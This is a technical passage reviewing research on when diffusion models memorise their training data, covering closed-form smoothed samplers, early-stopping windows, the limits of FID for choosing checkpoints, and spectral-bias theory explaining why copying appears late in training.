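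For a very large batch, this is equivalent to multiplying the smoothed density by the exponential of a quadratic function. The result is the closest density to the smoothed one, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all those with the required mean and covariance. On the circle, the quadratic term cancels part of the pull towards the centre, and the ring returned to its proper radius at all four widths in the table above, including the width at which it had collapsed to a point. A circle is an easy case for this correction because its covariance fixes its radius, whereas the covariance of a set of photographs determines much less about the shape of the set.

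Yao and Paulin tested the method on 27,000 celebrity faces from CelebA-HQ, again in the compressed space of an existing autoencoder. They compared it with a diffusion network trained on the same compressed vectors and with two samplers, Scarvelis and colleagues' and KNN-PFlow, which follows a nearest-neighbour estimate of the empirical score. They measured the memorised fraction with a distance test on the compressed vectors.

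| Sampler | FID (lower is better) | Memorised fraction | Training time | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SOLD | 12.4 | 0% | None | 413 ms, CPU |
| Smoothed score only | 13.3 | 0% | None | 548 ms, CPU |
| KNN-PFlow | 12.3 | 100% | None | 147 ms, CPU |
| Diffusion network | 16.6 | 0% | 1.3 hours | 0.1 ms, GPU |

The sampler with the best FID produced only copies, so choosing by FID alone would have selected the wrong method. Among the other three, MM-SOLD performed best, but its advantage over plain smoothing is small. The network is about 4,000 times faster per sample, although on different hardware, and would make up for its training time after roughly 11,000 images. The times exclude the autoencoder, which also had to be trained and which every method in the table uses to turn vectors into realistic faces. Yao and Paulin chose the settings on the same held-out images they used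 for the final scores. They note that a memorised fraction of zero rules out only copies within their threshold.

The moment correction made a bigger difference on 1,000 training images of handwritten eights. The best KID was 0.031 for MM-SOLD, 0.047 for plain smoothing and 0.103 for a diffusion network, which may have had too little data.

*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (Adibi, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with fixed parameters can run the smoothed sampler on examples given in its input. Its attention layers compute the same kind of normalised weights that appear in the empirical score. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and the hidden states of the language models examined in the paper followed a different pattern.

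### Robot actions

Averages of robot movements are more often usable than averages of photographs. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, apply the smoothed score to imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task from recorded demonstrations. The sampler generates a short sequence of actions a, given an observation z of the robot's surroundings. The weight of demonstration i, with actions aᵢ and observation zᵢ, is proportional to

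exp(−|a + ξ − m(t)aᵢ|² / 2σ²(t) − |z − zᵢ|² / 2b²)

The first term is the usual one, with a random shift ξ. The second term gives more weight to demonstrations recorded in similar situations, and b sets how similar they have to be. The shifts must stay small compared with the difference between alternative ways of doing the task, or the sampler would average a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right.

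In a test on a real robot arm, the policy had to push a T-shaped block to a marked position using only simulated demonstrations. It succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts. Preparation took half a second, compared with 4 hours 20 minutes to train a neural diffusion policy. Choosing an action on a mobile processor took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.64 for the neural policy.

Mishra and Manchester also ran simulated benchmarks. The scores below are the share of the target area covered in the pushing task and the success rate in the other tasks. The nearest-neighbour policy reproduces the actions of similar demonstrations. The scores for the neural policy come from earlier work.

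| Task | Smoothed score | Nearest neighbour | Neural diffusion policy (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Move a can | 0.29 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Fit a square nut | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Transport an object | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Hang a tool | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

The smoothed policy is far better than copying on most tasks, but matches the neural policy only on the first. Mishra and Manchester attribute the poor result with the can to its widely varying starting positions, which leave few demonstrations close to any given situation. Where one demonstration is much closer than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight and the policy copies it. Smoothing over actions can't prevent this, because the observation term has already put nearly all the weight on that demonstration.

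## Early stopping of training in experiments

Early stopping ends training before the network gets close to the empirical score. It leaves the loss and the network unchanged, whereas penalties, density floors and smoothing deliberately change the score. Early stopping can work because a network usually learns to generate good samples some time before it starts to generate copies of its training data. Several groups have measured how long this interval lasts and what it depends on.

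### Two times in the training of a face generator

Bonnaire and colleagues trained a U-Net, the usual convolutional network for image diffusion, on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 × 32 grey pixels. The network had 4 million parameters. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which at each step adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on a random batch of training images. Each batch held 512 images, or the whole training set if that was smaller. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 samples, computed the FID against 10,000 unseen faces, and counted copies with the ratio test.

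The FID fell quickly and levelled off after about 100,000 steps, the generalisation time τ_gen, whatever the size of the training set. The memorised fraction stayed at zero for longer. It began to rise after about 300N steps, the memorisation time τ_mem, where N is the number of training examples. τ_mem also grew in proportion to N when Bonnaire and colleagues tried looser and stricter thresholds in the ratio test.

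The safe window for stopping lies between the two times.

| Training faces N | τ_gen (steps) | τ_mem ≈ 300N (steps) | Safe window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100,000 | 90,000 | None |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 207,000 steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million | 9.7 million steps |

The two times are equal at about 333 faces. The window exists only above that size, and it lengthens by 300 steps with each extra face. One run on 1,024 faces illustrates the middle row. After 190,000 steps, inside the window, the network's samples included no copies and had an FID of 35.1. After 1.62 million steps, about five times τ_mem, 47.2 per cent of its samples were copies.

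"No copies" here means none in 10,000 samples, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03 per cent, or 300 copies in a million images. τ_mem therefore marks the point where copying becomes measurable, and a few copies may appear earlier.

For large training sets, the window is longer than most training runs. Bonnaire and colleagues took about 50 hours to train for two million steps on two data-centre GPUs. At that speed, a network trained on 32,768 faces would reach τ_mem after ten days, and one trained on a million faces after about ten months. Marion and Wu think models trained on large datasets rarely copy mainly because training ends before τ_mem.

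### Other networks and other data

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same pattern with much larger networks. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, using Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. At first the training and held-out losses fell together. Then the held-out loss rose while the training loss kept falling, and the networks began to produce more and more copies of training images. The number of steps before the losses diverged was roughly proportional to the number of training images.

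At the split, the network trained on 16,384 images had an FID of 5.4, and the ratio test identified none of its samples as copies. By the end of all the runs, at 262,144 steps, about 1 per cent of this network's samples were copies, while the networks trained on the smaller sets had reached 100 per cent.

These runs also show that the figure of 300 steps per example doesn't apply to other set-ups. With 16,384 images, copies had already appeared by step 262,144, which is only 16 steps per example. Favero and colleagues' network had by then made 2,048 passes through the training set, while the face generator began to copy only after about 154,000 passes. The two experiments differ in optimiser, network size, batch size and images, so the gap has no single explanation. On simple synthetic data, Bonnaire and colleagues found that switching from SGD to Adam moved both τ_gen and τ_mem to much earlier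 steps.

This makes the safety margin in ordinary practice look smaller than the face experiment suggests. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) estimate that the standard training recipe for DDPM, an early and widely imitated diffusion model, shows the network each CIFAR-10 image about 2,000 times. That is as many as in Favero and colleagues' run, although the DDPM network is much smaller and so should start copying later.

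Favero and colleagues saw the same sequence in text. They trained a language model that generates by filling in masked characters on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages of 256 characters each. The held-out loss fell, then rose sharply as the model started to reproduce training passages with only a few wrong characters. The onset of memorisation was again proportional to N. They also found linear scaling when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of captioned web images.

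Favero and colleagues also tested what a network learns before it starts to copy. They trained two networks on sets of 2,048 faces, with no face in common, and generated images from both with identical random noise. The two networks produced nearly the same images until the losses split, after which each network's images moved towards its own training set. What the networks learned before the split therefore came from features that the two training sets share. This is stronger evidence of novelty than a low count from a copy test, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

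Baptista and colleagues trained a small network on their 20 points in the plane for 5,000 to 300,000 passes. The longer they trained, the more samples fell within 0.1 of a training point. They also trained a U-Net on two 64 × 64 images, one with a filled square in the top left corner and the other with one in the bottom right. After 6,000, 10,000 and 20,000 passes, some samples were clean images that resembled the training images but matched neither. After 50,000 passes, all 16 plotted samples were copies. Networks trained on eight images of squares in random positions also went from generating new images to generating copies as training continued.

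Early stopping can produce novel images even with two training images. Fidelity is hard to define here, because two images are compatible with many distributions and the network's inductive biases determine what the new images look like.

### Repetition as an explanation

An obvious possible explanation for the linear growth of τ_mem is that copying begins once the network has seen each training example often enough, and a larger training set only increases the number of steps this takes. If each step uses B images, then after τ steps the network has seen each example about τB/N times. At τ = τ_mem = 300N, this number is 300B, which doesn't depend on N.

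Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by training on sets of 128 to 512 faces and using the whole set at every step. Each face then appears exactly once per step, so under the repetition account τ_mem should be the same for every N. But τ_mem grew in proportion to N. A network trained on 512 faces started copying after about four times as many passes through its training set as a network trained on 128. They obtained the same result with up to 4,096 training points from two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions, using both SGD and Adam.

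Favero and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 128 examples from a 64-dimensional Gaussian, varying the batch size from 8 to the full 128. Each example appears 16 times as often per step with the largest batch as with the smallest, yet the network began to fit the empirical score after the same number of steps. They conclude that memorisation depends on the number of optimisation steps, not on how many times each example appears.

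Marion and Wu, by contrast, trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 128 images and found that the number of steps before the losses split was inversely proportional to the batch size. The curves for different batch sizes therefore lined up when plotted against passes through the data, as the repetition account predicts.

| Data | Optimiser | What varied | Steps before memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
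| Faces | SGD with momentum | N from 128 to 512, batch = N | Proportional to N |
| Gaussian clusters, 8 dimensions | SGD with momentum; Adam | N up to 4,096, batch = N | Proportional to N |
| Gaussian, 64 dimensions | SGD | Batch from 8 to 128, N = 128 | Unchanged |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | Batch from 16 to 128, N fixed | Proportional to 1/batch |

Marion and Wu's rule can't hold for every batch size and every problem. Combined with linear growth in N, it makes τ_mem proportional to N/B, so τ_mem would be constant with full batches (B = N), which contradicts the first two rows. Their largest batch was at most a sixteenth of the training set, so their experiment provides little evidence about full batches.

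The optimiser probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Under plain SGD with a small learning rate, a larger batch makes each step less noisy but leaves the average step unchanged, so the number of steps to memorisation should hardly change. Adam divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, and with small batches most of that size is noise from the random choice of images. A larger batch reduces this noise, so Adam divides by less and the useful part of the step grows, in proportion to √B when noise dominates. Going from 16 to 128 images would then shorten the time to memorisation by a factor of 2.8, in the direction that Marion and Wu observed but well short of the factor of eight. The effect disappears once the batch is large enough for the noise to be small, which would fit the full-batch runs with Adam. None of the three groups varied the batch size under both optimisers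 on the same network, which would test this explanation directly.

The full-batch runs show that copying does not start after a fixed number of repetitions. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the loss, whose shape changes with N so that a larger set takes more steps to overfit. The runs don't rule out that repetition contributes to copying, since every network in them saw its training examples many times.

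For early stopping, the dispute matters only when the batch size changes. At a fixed batch size, both accounts predict that doubling the training set doubles the safe number of steps. But a developer who moves from a batch size of 64 to 512 should measure τ_mem again. Marion and Wu also found that smaller batches gave better fidelity before memorisation and had almost no effect on the number of passes at which it began, so a small batch may be worth using for the fidelity alone.

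### What FID misses

Developers usually choose a checkpoint, a saved state of the network, by its FID, but this works badly when the network can copy its training images. Marion and Wu tracked FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance throughout training, measuring each against the training images and against held-out images. The sliced Wasserstein distance compares two sets of images along many one-dimensional projections of their features. For both measures, the distance to the training images stayed almost equal to the distance to the held-out images, even as the networks went from generating new images to generating copies.

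A network that copies its training set also scores well against held-out images. The training and held-out images come from the same distribution, so the two sets aren't far apart. By the triangle inequality, a set of samples can't be much closer to one than to the other.

Two other papers show that models that copy their training data can get better FIDs. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared many configurations on CIFAR-10 and faces, and the ones that copied more tended to have lower FIDs. According to *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026), when the training set is just past the size at which copying stops, the samples are blurred and the FID rises to a local peak, then improves again with more data. Near that size, a developer who compared two models by FID alone could choose the one that copies.

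FID can also mislead about when to stop training. In a run by Marion and Wu on 2,048 images, both distances fell, rose and fell again, although the training loss was already low when they rose. The researchers had expected the distances to fall until memorisation and then rise, and they call the observed pattern a double descent. It appeared against both training and held-out images, so the rise doesn't indicate overfitting in the usual sense. Marion and Wu point out the same shape in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curve for 1,024 faces, but they did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

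The cause of the double descent that Marion and Wu observed is unknown. They suspected that the network learns coarse structure at high noise before fine detail at low noise, but they found no meaningful pattern when they split the loss by noise level. Their double descent occurs over the course of training and doesn't appear in the held-out loss, whereas Urfin and colleagues describe one that appears in the held-out loss as the network gets larger.

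Some of the changes in FID may come from a stage between good samples and whole copies. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, studied this stage by training on 20,000 artificial strings built from a grammar in which some rules are much more common than others. Early in memorisation, the network overproduced fragments that were common in the training set and still rarely copied whole strings. They compare this to the bland, repetitive output that people call "slop", and report the same effect in models trained on images.

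To measure it, they worked out how often a fair generator would reproduce training fragments by chance. Suppose a share f of all the valid fragments of some type occurs in the training set. A fair generator then matches a training fragment with probability f. If the network matches one with probability q, the estimated degree of partial copying is

λ = (q − f) / (1 − f)

For example, if f = 0.30 and q = 0.44, λ is 0.2, as if the network copied a fifth of its fragments and generated the rest fairly. The estimate treats any excess of training fragments as copying, whatever its cause, so it can overstate copying. But it detects a loss of fidelity that a test for whole copies would miss.

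Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the network copied strings made of common fragments before other strings, even though no string occurred twice in the training set. So τ_mem is an average over examples, and the network may copy the most typical ones before then.

### Choosing the stopping point

The loss on held-out examples is the most useful signal in these experiments. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the first copies consistently appear some time after the training and held-out losses diverge, because a network has to fit the empirical score quite closely before its samples land on training images. Stopping when the losses diverge therefore ends training before copying becomes measurable. The lag also affects comparisons between papers, because Marion and Wu, like Favero and colleagues, date memorisation from the divergence, while Bonnaire and colleagues date it from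 the first copies.

The split should be clearest at low noise, where the empirical and true scores differ most. Bonnaire and colleagues measured both losses at a single noise level with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Averaging the loss over all noise levels would make the split harder to see.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes another signal, the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends when the input image changes slightly. Like the held-out loss, it can be measured without generating samples. In networks trained on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images, the curvature on training images rose well before any copying, so it was useless as a warning. The curvature on held-out images fell to a minimum and then rose as heavy memorisation began, which may be too late for someone who wants no copies at all.

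These findings suggest the following procedure.

1. Remove duplicates from the data, then set aside a few thousand examples. If a held-out image has a near-duplicate in the training set, its loss will keep falling while the network memorises.
2. Train the network on several small subsets, with the optimiser, learning rate and batch size planned for the full run. For each subset, record the step at which the gap between held-out and training loss first exceeds a fixed threshold, and extrapolate to the full training set. Favero and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with subsets of up to 2,048 images, and predicted the split for 16,384 images to within 12 per cent.
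3. During the full run, save checkpoints often and follow both losses at low noise. Using the same noise vectors every time makes small changes easier to see.
4. Discard every checkpoint from after the split. Among the rest, choose the one with the lowest FID against held-out images, and don't end the run at the first rise in FID, because it may fall again before the losses split.
5. Generate as many samples as possible from the chosen checkpoint and test them for copies. Running the same test on held-out images shows how many matches occur by chance.

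The order of the fourth step matters because FID is a fair guide only among checkpoints from before copying began. If the sampler uses a running average of the network's parameters, as Marion and Wu's did, the losses should also be computed with the averaged network, because it lags behind the latest network.

The extrapolation saves computation but can't replace the held-out loss. A 12 per cent error is small compared with the window for 32,768 faces, but the window for 400 faces runs only from 100,000 to 120,000 steps. An error of that size could therefore put the predicted stopping point after the first copies appear.

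Stopping in this way need not produce a worse model. Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small sets of face images. The large networks, when stopped early, had lower held-out loss and lower FID than networks of any size trained to the end.

### Too few examples

Early stopping fails when the training set is so small that the model starts producing copies (τ_mem) before its samples stop improving (τ_gen). With 300 faces, copies appear at about 90,000 steps, but the samples keep improving until about 100,000. Every checkpoint with the best FID therefore produces copies, and stopping before copies appear gives worse samples. A larger network shortens both times by about the same proportion, so copies still appear before the samples stop improving.

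An open window also doesn't guarantee good samples. In the face experiment, τ_gen is the step at which the FID stops improving, and the FID may still be poor at that point. Favero and colleagues' two networks, each trained on 2,048 faces, agreed closely before the split, but their images often had plausible details that didn't form a plausible face.

Favero and colleagues studied this limit with a grammar, which let them check every sample exactly. Each string starts as one symbol. At each of three levels, rules expand every symbol into two, so the final string has eight characters. With 16 symbols at each level and four possible expansions for each symbol, a network needs about 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 strings to learn all the rules, and about as many training steps.

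With 256 or 1,024 training strings, the network produced valid strings only when it started to copy the training data. With 4,096 or more, the share of invalid strings fell below 15 per cent before copying began, and the useful period grew with the training set. The number of steps needed to learn the rules depends on the grammar, while the number of steps before copying depends on the size of the training set. With a small training set, copying therefore begins before the network has learned the harder rules.

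Favero and colleagues trained a network on 1,024 strings from a deeper grammar with five levels of rules, though learning all five would have taken about 10,000. Before memorisation, the network learned the rules that govern neighbouring characters. It never learned the two levels that govern the string as a whole, and its strings obeyed those rules only once they were copies of training strings. Early stopping therefore gave samples that were new and locally correct but wrong as a whole.

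Two networks trained on different sets of 1,024 strings gave nearly the same output until they memorised their training data, although neither had learned the deepest rules of the grammar. Their agreement was good evidence that their output was novel, but it would not have revealed that these rules were missing.

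## Why networks learn to copy late in training

In these experiments, networks learned what their training sets had in common before they learned individual examples. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute this order to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit smooth functions before rapidly varying ones.

The empirical score has a smooth part and a jagged part. With training points at +1 and −1, the empirical score is a gentle curve at high noise, close to the true score. At low noise it has a sharp step midway between the two points, with a slope of about 1/σ⁴. A larger training set produces many such steps, and their positions depend on which examples are in the set. A network that has learned only the smooth part has a score close to the true one. It starts to copy when it fits the steps.

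### A network with a fixed first layer

Bonnaire and colleagues make this precise with a random-features network, which has two layers but trains only the second. At a fixed noise level its score is

s(x) = (1/√p) · A tanh(Rx/√d)

The matrix R contains fixed random numbers. Multiplying the noisy input x by R gives p numbers, and applying tanh to each gives p "features". Training adjusts only the matrix A, which combines the features into a score. The data are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so the true score is a linear function of x.

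The output is linear in A, so the training loss is a convex quadratic function of A. Its curvature depends on a single p × p matrix U, which holds the average product of every pair of features over the noised training examples. The weights can change independently along each eigenvector of U, because moving along one doesn't affect the slope of the loss along the others.

If the weights start at zero and gradient descent takes small steps, the weights approach the minimum exponentially in each direction. After training time τ they have covered a fraction

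1 − exp(−2σ²λτ · d/p)

of the distance, where λ is the eigenvalue for that direction and τ is the number of steps times the learning rate, divided by d². The network learns directions with large eigenvalues quickly and directions with small eigenvalues slowly.

### Two groups of eigenvalues

In high dimension, the features behave like a linear function of x plus a remainder that looks like random noise. The linear part is common to all examples and spans only d directions. The remainder is nearly unrelated from one example to the next, so each of the N training examples has its own direction.

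Bonnaire and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for the case where p is larger than N and N is much larger than d.

| Number of eigenvalues | Size | What the network learns there |
|---|---|---|
| d | About p/d times a constant, whatever N is | The linear function, which is the true score |
| N | Between s² + v²(√(p/N) − 1)² and s² + v²(√(p/N) + 1)² | Corrections for individual training examples |
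| p − N − d | s² | Nothing that affects the training or held-out loss |

The constants v² and s² split the variance of the remainder. The constant v² is the part that stays the same when one example receives fresh noise, and s² is the part that changes with the noise and vanishes as the noise goes to zero.

Bonnaire and colleagues plot the spectrum for p = 64d and N = 32d at very low noise. For tanh features, these formulas give values between about 18 and 30 for the d large eigenvalues and between about 0.005 and 0.16 for the N small ones. When the network has learned 95 per cent of the slowest direction in the large group, it has learned less than 3 per cent of the fastest direction in the small group.

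Between these two stages, the training and held-out losses are almost equal, and the squared error of the learned score plateaus. In the simulations, larger training sets lowered this plateau, roughly in proportion to √(d/N). More data therefore improves the fidelity of an early-stopped model as well as delaying copying.

### Deriving the memorisation time

The memorisation time follows from the lower edge of the small group, λ_min. A direction with this eigenvalue takes a time of about

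τ_mem = p / (d σ² λ_min)

If p is much larger than N, then √(p/N) is much larger than 1 and s² is negligible, so λ_min is approximately v²p/N. Substituting this gives

τ_mem ≈ N / (d σ² v²)

The number of parameters cancels, and the memorisation time is proportional to N. The upper edge of the group also approaches v²p/N, so the network learns all N corrections at about the same time.

The same calculation for the large group gives a τ_gen that doesn't depend on N. With tanh features at low noise, τ_mem is about 13N/d times τ_gen.

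The factor of N arises because the training loss is an average over N examples. A correction that helps with only one example reduces the loss by 1/N as much as a correction that helps with all of them, so gradient descent learns it N times more slowly. This holds even if every step uses the whole training set, which explains why τ_mem still grew with N in the full-batch face experiments.

The proportionality is only approximate when p is not much larger than N. Bonnaire and colleagues simulated networks with p = 64d and N between 4d and 32d, at a noise variance of 0.18. When N increases eightfold, from 4d to 32d, the formula gives a τ_mem about 8.6 times as long. Dividing the training time by τ_mem made the simulated loss curves for the different training sets line up.

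### Early stopping and a ridge penalty on the weights

Early stopping therefore acts as a filter that lets through directions with large eigenvalues and blocks those with small ones. A ridge penalty on the weights, a term α|A|² in the loss, does nearly the same. It adds α to the curvature in every direction, which barely matters where the curvature is already large. If time is measured so that gradient descent covers 1 − exp(−λτ) of the distance to the minimum, the two filters are

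early stopping: 1 − exp(−λτ)

ridge penalty: λ/(λ + α)

With α = 1/τ, both are close to λτ when λτ is small and close to 1 when λτ is large. In between, early stopping keeps more, by at most about 30 per cent.

The Tikhonov penalty on the score multiplies the curvature of the loss by 1 + γ in every direction instead of adding a constant to it, because in this model the matrix U determines both the curvature and the average squared size of the score. The solution therefore shrinks by the same factor, 1/(1 + γ), in every direction.

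The next table shows all three applied to the eigenvalues in the example above, with strengths chosen so that each leaves about 4 per cent of the fastest direction in the small group.

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Early stopping, τ = 0.25 | Ridge on the weights, α = 4 | Tikhonov on the score, γ = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest in the large group | 18 | 99% | 82% | 4% |
| Fastest in the small group | 0.16 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
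| Slowest in the small group | 0.005 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% |

Early stopping and the ridge penalty keep most of the true score while removing the corrections for individual examples. The Tikhonov penalty cannot remove those corrections without also shrinking the true score. Even if γ grows as the noise falls, as in the version by Baptista and colleagues, the penalty shrinks both at low noise.

### Why overfitting is not benign

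Statisticians call overfitting benign when a regression model fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts well. Diffusion training also minimises a squared error, but *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at low noise, benign overfitting would require a training set that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

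Their argument starts from the distance between the two scores. In the example with training points at +1 and −1, the true score at x = 0.5 and σ² = 0.01 is about −0.5 and the empirical score is +50, so any learned score is at least 25 away from one of them. A network can be close to both scores only if they are close to each other, which requires a lot of data. If the squared errors relative to both scores, added up over all coordinates and integrated over the noising time, are at most 1/32, then

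N ≥ (8σ√d)^(−D/2)

Here σ is the lowest noise level used in training, which must be small enough for the theorem to apply, and D is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. The bound holds for every architecture. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10 on a surface of dimension 20, it requires about 3.5 million examples at σ = 0.0005.

The theorem is much weaker at the noise levels used in practice. Many implementations stop at σ ≈ 0.0045 or above, where the bound's right-hand side is below one for CIFAR-10, so it excludes nothing. The evidence at these noise levels comes from a simplified model and from experiments.

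The simplified model is a linear network trained on N examples in d dimensions, with N < d. The training data therefore do not vary in at least d − N directions. In regression, the data do not determine the fitted function in those directions, and the solution with the smallest weights sets it to zero there, which often does little harm. In a diffusion model, the added noise varies in every direction, so the loss determines the score even in the directions where the data do not vary. The noise, with variance σ², is the only source of variance in those directions, so the exact solution has slope −1/σ² and pulls every sample to the same value along each of them.

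Farghly and colleagues solve the training dynamics of this model. In a missing direction, the slope of the score after training time τ is

−(1/σ²) · (1 − exp(−2σ⁴τ))

If the true distribution has variance 1 in that direction, the correct slope in the variance-preserving process is −1. At σ² = 0.01, the learned slope changes as follows.

| Training time τ | Learned slope (correct value −1) |
|---|---|
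| 5 | −0.1 |
| 50 | −1.0 |
| 500 | −9.5 |
| 5,000 | −63 |
| 50,000 | −100 |

The slope passes its correct value at a training time of about 1/(2σ²) and reaches its final, wrong value only at a time of order 1/σ⁴. Stopping at a time of order 1/σ² therefore keeps the error bounded at any noise level, while after full training the error grows without limit as the noise decreases.

Stopping at τ = 50 leaves the network with only 63 per cent of the slope in a direction where the training data have variance 1. The best stopping time also depends on the noise level. At σ² = 0.1, the slope in a missing direction is already −6.3 by τ = 50, so no single stopping time suits a network trained on all noise levels.

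However, training one network on all noise levels is itself a form of regularisation. Farghly and colleagues consider the extreme case of a linear score that must be the same at every noise level. Its slope in a missing direction is −1 divided by an average noise variance, so it stays bounded. They show that at low noise this is formally similar to adding a ridge penalty. But the shared score can't be exactly right at any one noise level, so some error remains even with unlimited data.

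They tested this on images with a U-Net that receives no information about the noise level. They trained it on a range of noise levels and measured its error at the lowest level. As they widened the range, the training error rose, while the test error first fell and then rose.

In their main image experiment, they trained U-Nets with different numbers of features to convergence on a subset of CIFAR-10. The smallest networks produced poor images, medium-sized ones produced new images, and the largest reproduced the training set. Test error fell and then rose as network size increased, but with early stopping it did not grow with size.

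Farghly and colleagues conclude that diffusion models don't show double descent, in which test error rises to a peak and then falls again as networks get larger. Urfin and colleagues did find such a peak when they gave each of the N training examples a fixed number m of noise vectors instead of drawing fresh noise at every step. In the random-features model, the peak comes when the network is just large enough to fit all Nm noisy examples. Standard training uses around 2,000 noise vectors per image, so the peak comes only at very large network sizes. With unlimited noise vectors there is no peak in this model, so the two results are compatible.

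They also agree that overfitting is harmful, and Urfin and colleagues explain why the second descent doesn't help. Beyond the peak, networks trained on different datasets differ less from one another, as in regression. But each network gets closer to the empirical score of its own training set, so their average gets further from the true score. The held-out loss therefore levels off above its earlier minimum. An optimal ridge penalty removes both the peak and this plateau, and the largest networks then have the lowest held-out loss.

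### Data with a few dominant directions

So far the data have had the same variance in every direction, but in images the variance differs greatly between directions. Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, study linear networks trained on data whose variances fall off as a power law, as they do in photographs. The directions with the most variance usually describe large features, such as background colour or the placement of shadows, and those with less variance describe finer detail.

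The network learns a direction at a speed proportional to m²Λ + σ², where Λ is the variance of the training data in that direction. At σ² = 0.01, it learns a direction with variance 1 about 100 times as fast as one missing from the training set. Spectral bias therefore helps in two ways, because the network learns the main features of the data first and the missing directions last.

When N is smaller than d, overfitting does less damage if the variances fall off steeply, because a direction missing from the training set then usually has little variance in the true distribution. The held-out loss also takes longer to reach its minimum but then rises more gradually, which leaves more time to stop. Larger training sets also delay the best stopping time.

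Once N exceeds d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension is about d/(4N), whatever the data's spectrum. A linear network needs far less data than the exponential amounts required for a general distribution, because it only has to learn a mean and a covariance.

Merger and Goldt also add a ridge penalty on the weights that is stronger at low noise. This has the same effect as adding a constant c to the variance of the training data in every direction. The best value of c is smaller for larger training sets and for steeper spectra, because too large a value hides real structure in low-variance directions.

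This allows a direct comparison of the ridge penalty with the Tikhonov penalty of Baptista and colleagues. For the variance exploding process with c = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, both penalties change the slope of the score from −100 to −9.1 in a missing direction. In a direction where the training data have variance 1, the ridge penalty changes the slope only from −0.99 to −0.90, while the Tikhonov penalty changes it to −0.09.

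They also found that linear networks learn equally fast and end with the same score whether they predict the clean image or the noise, but their held-out losses differ. When the network predicts the clean image, the missing directions add only a constant to the gap between held-out and training loss. With steep spectra, the clean-image loss barely differed between training sets of three sizes, while the noise-prediction loss differed clearly. The noise-prediction loss is therefore the better guide for early stopping.

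A linear network can overfit without copying. It always generates samples from a Gaussian, so when it overfits, its samples lack some of the variation in the true distribution but don't match individual training examples. Merger and Goldt trained U-Nets on the same images and found that they copied when N was small and stopped copying when N was around d, while the linear networks' samples were more diverse. On larger training sets, the U-Nets behaved more like linear networks, except in the directions with the most variance at low noise, where the non-Gaussian structure of images should matter most.

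### Learning the surface before the examples

For data on a curved surface, Shen and colleagues argue that a network can learn the shape of the surface before it learns how the data are distributed along it. They start from an approximation to the true score at low noise:

s(x, t) ≈ −(x − P(x))/σ² + (terms that stay bounded as σ goes to zero)

P(x) is the point on the surface nearest to x. The first term pulls the sample back to the surface and grows without limit as the noise falls. The bounded terms depend on the surface's curvature and the density along it. A network can therefore have a large error in its score and still return samples to the surface, as long as the error grows more slowly than 1/σ².

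Shen and colleagues tracked this during training. The distance between the samples and the surface fell quickly, while the memorised fraction stayed low until later. The learned score also aligned early with the direction to the nearest point on the surface.

This alignment is evidence of fidelity but not of novelty, because the empirical score is also aligned this way. When d is much larger than D, the noise added to a training example points mostly off the surface. For CIFAR-10 and a surface of dimension 20, the cosine between the direction back to the training example and the direction back to the surface is typically 0.997. A network that copies would therefore score almost as well on alignment as one that doesn't.

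They prove that a smooth surface takes less data to learn than the distribution on it, but this theorem doesn't describe training either. It assumes that the network is restricted to scores that point towards some smooth surface through the training points, and that the surface's dimension is known. The evidence that networks also learn the surface earlier in training is experimental.

The linear theory predicts a different order. A linear network learns directions off the surface as slowly as directions in which the training set lacks variance only by chance, because the data has no variance in either. Early stopping would then keep the score from suppressing variation in directions that should vary, but it would also leave noise in directions off the surface. If deep networks do learn the surface early, they must use something that a linear network lacks, perhaps the assumption that the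 surface continues smoothly between examples.

### Deep networks trained with Adam

The main prediction, that τ_mem is proportional to N, holds beyond the random-features model. Bonnaire and colleagues confirmed it with Adam on synthetic data, and Marion and Wu confirmed it for U-Nets trained with Adam on CIFAR-10. The scaling may be so robust because each example contributes only 1/N of the loss, whatever the network.

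The exact filter is less likely to carry over to deep networks trained with Adam. Adam enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are small, so a direction with a small eigenvalue need not be learned slowly. This fits the observation that τ_gen and τ_mem both come much earlier with Adam. In a deep network the features also change during training, so the directions and their eigenvalues change too.

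In the random-features model, neither time depends on the network size p once p is much larger than N, but in the face experiments both times were inversely proportional to the width of the U-Net.

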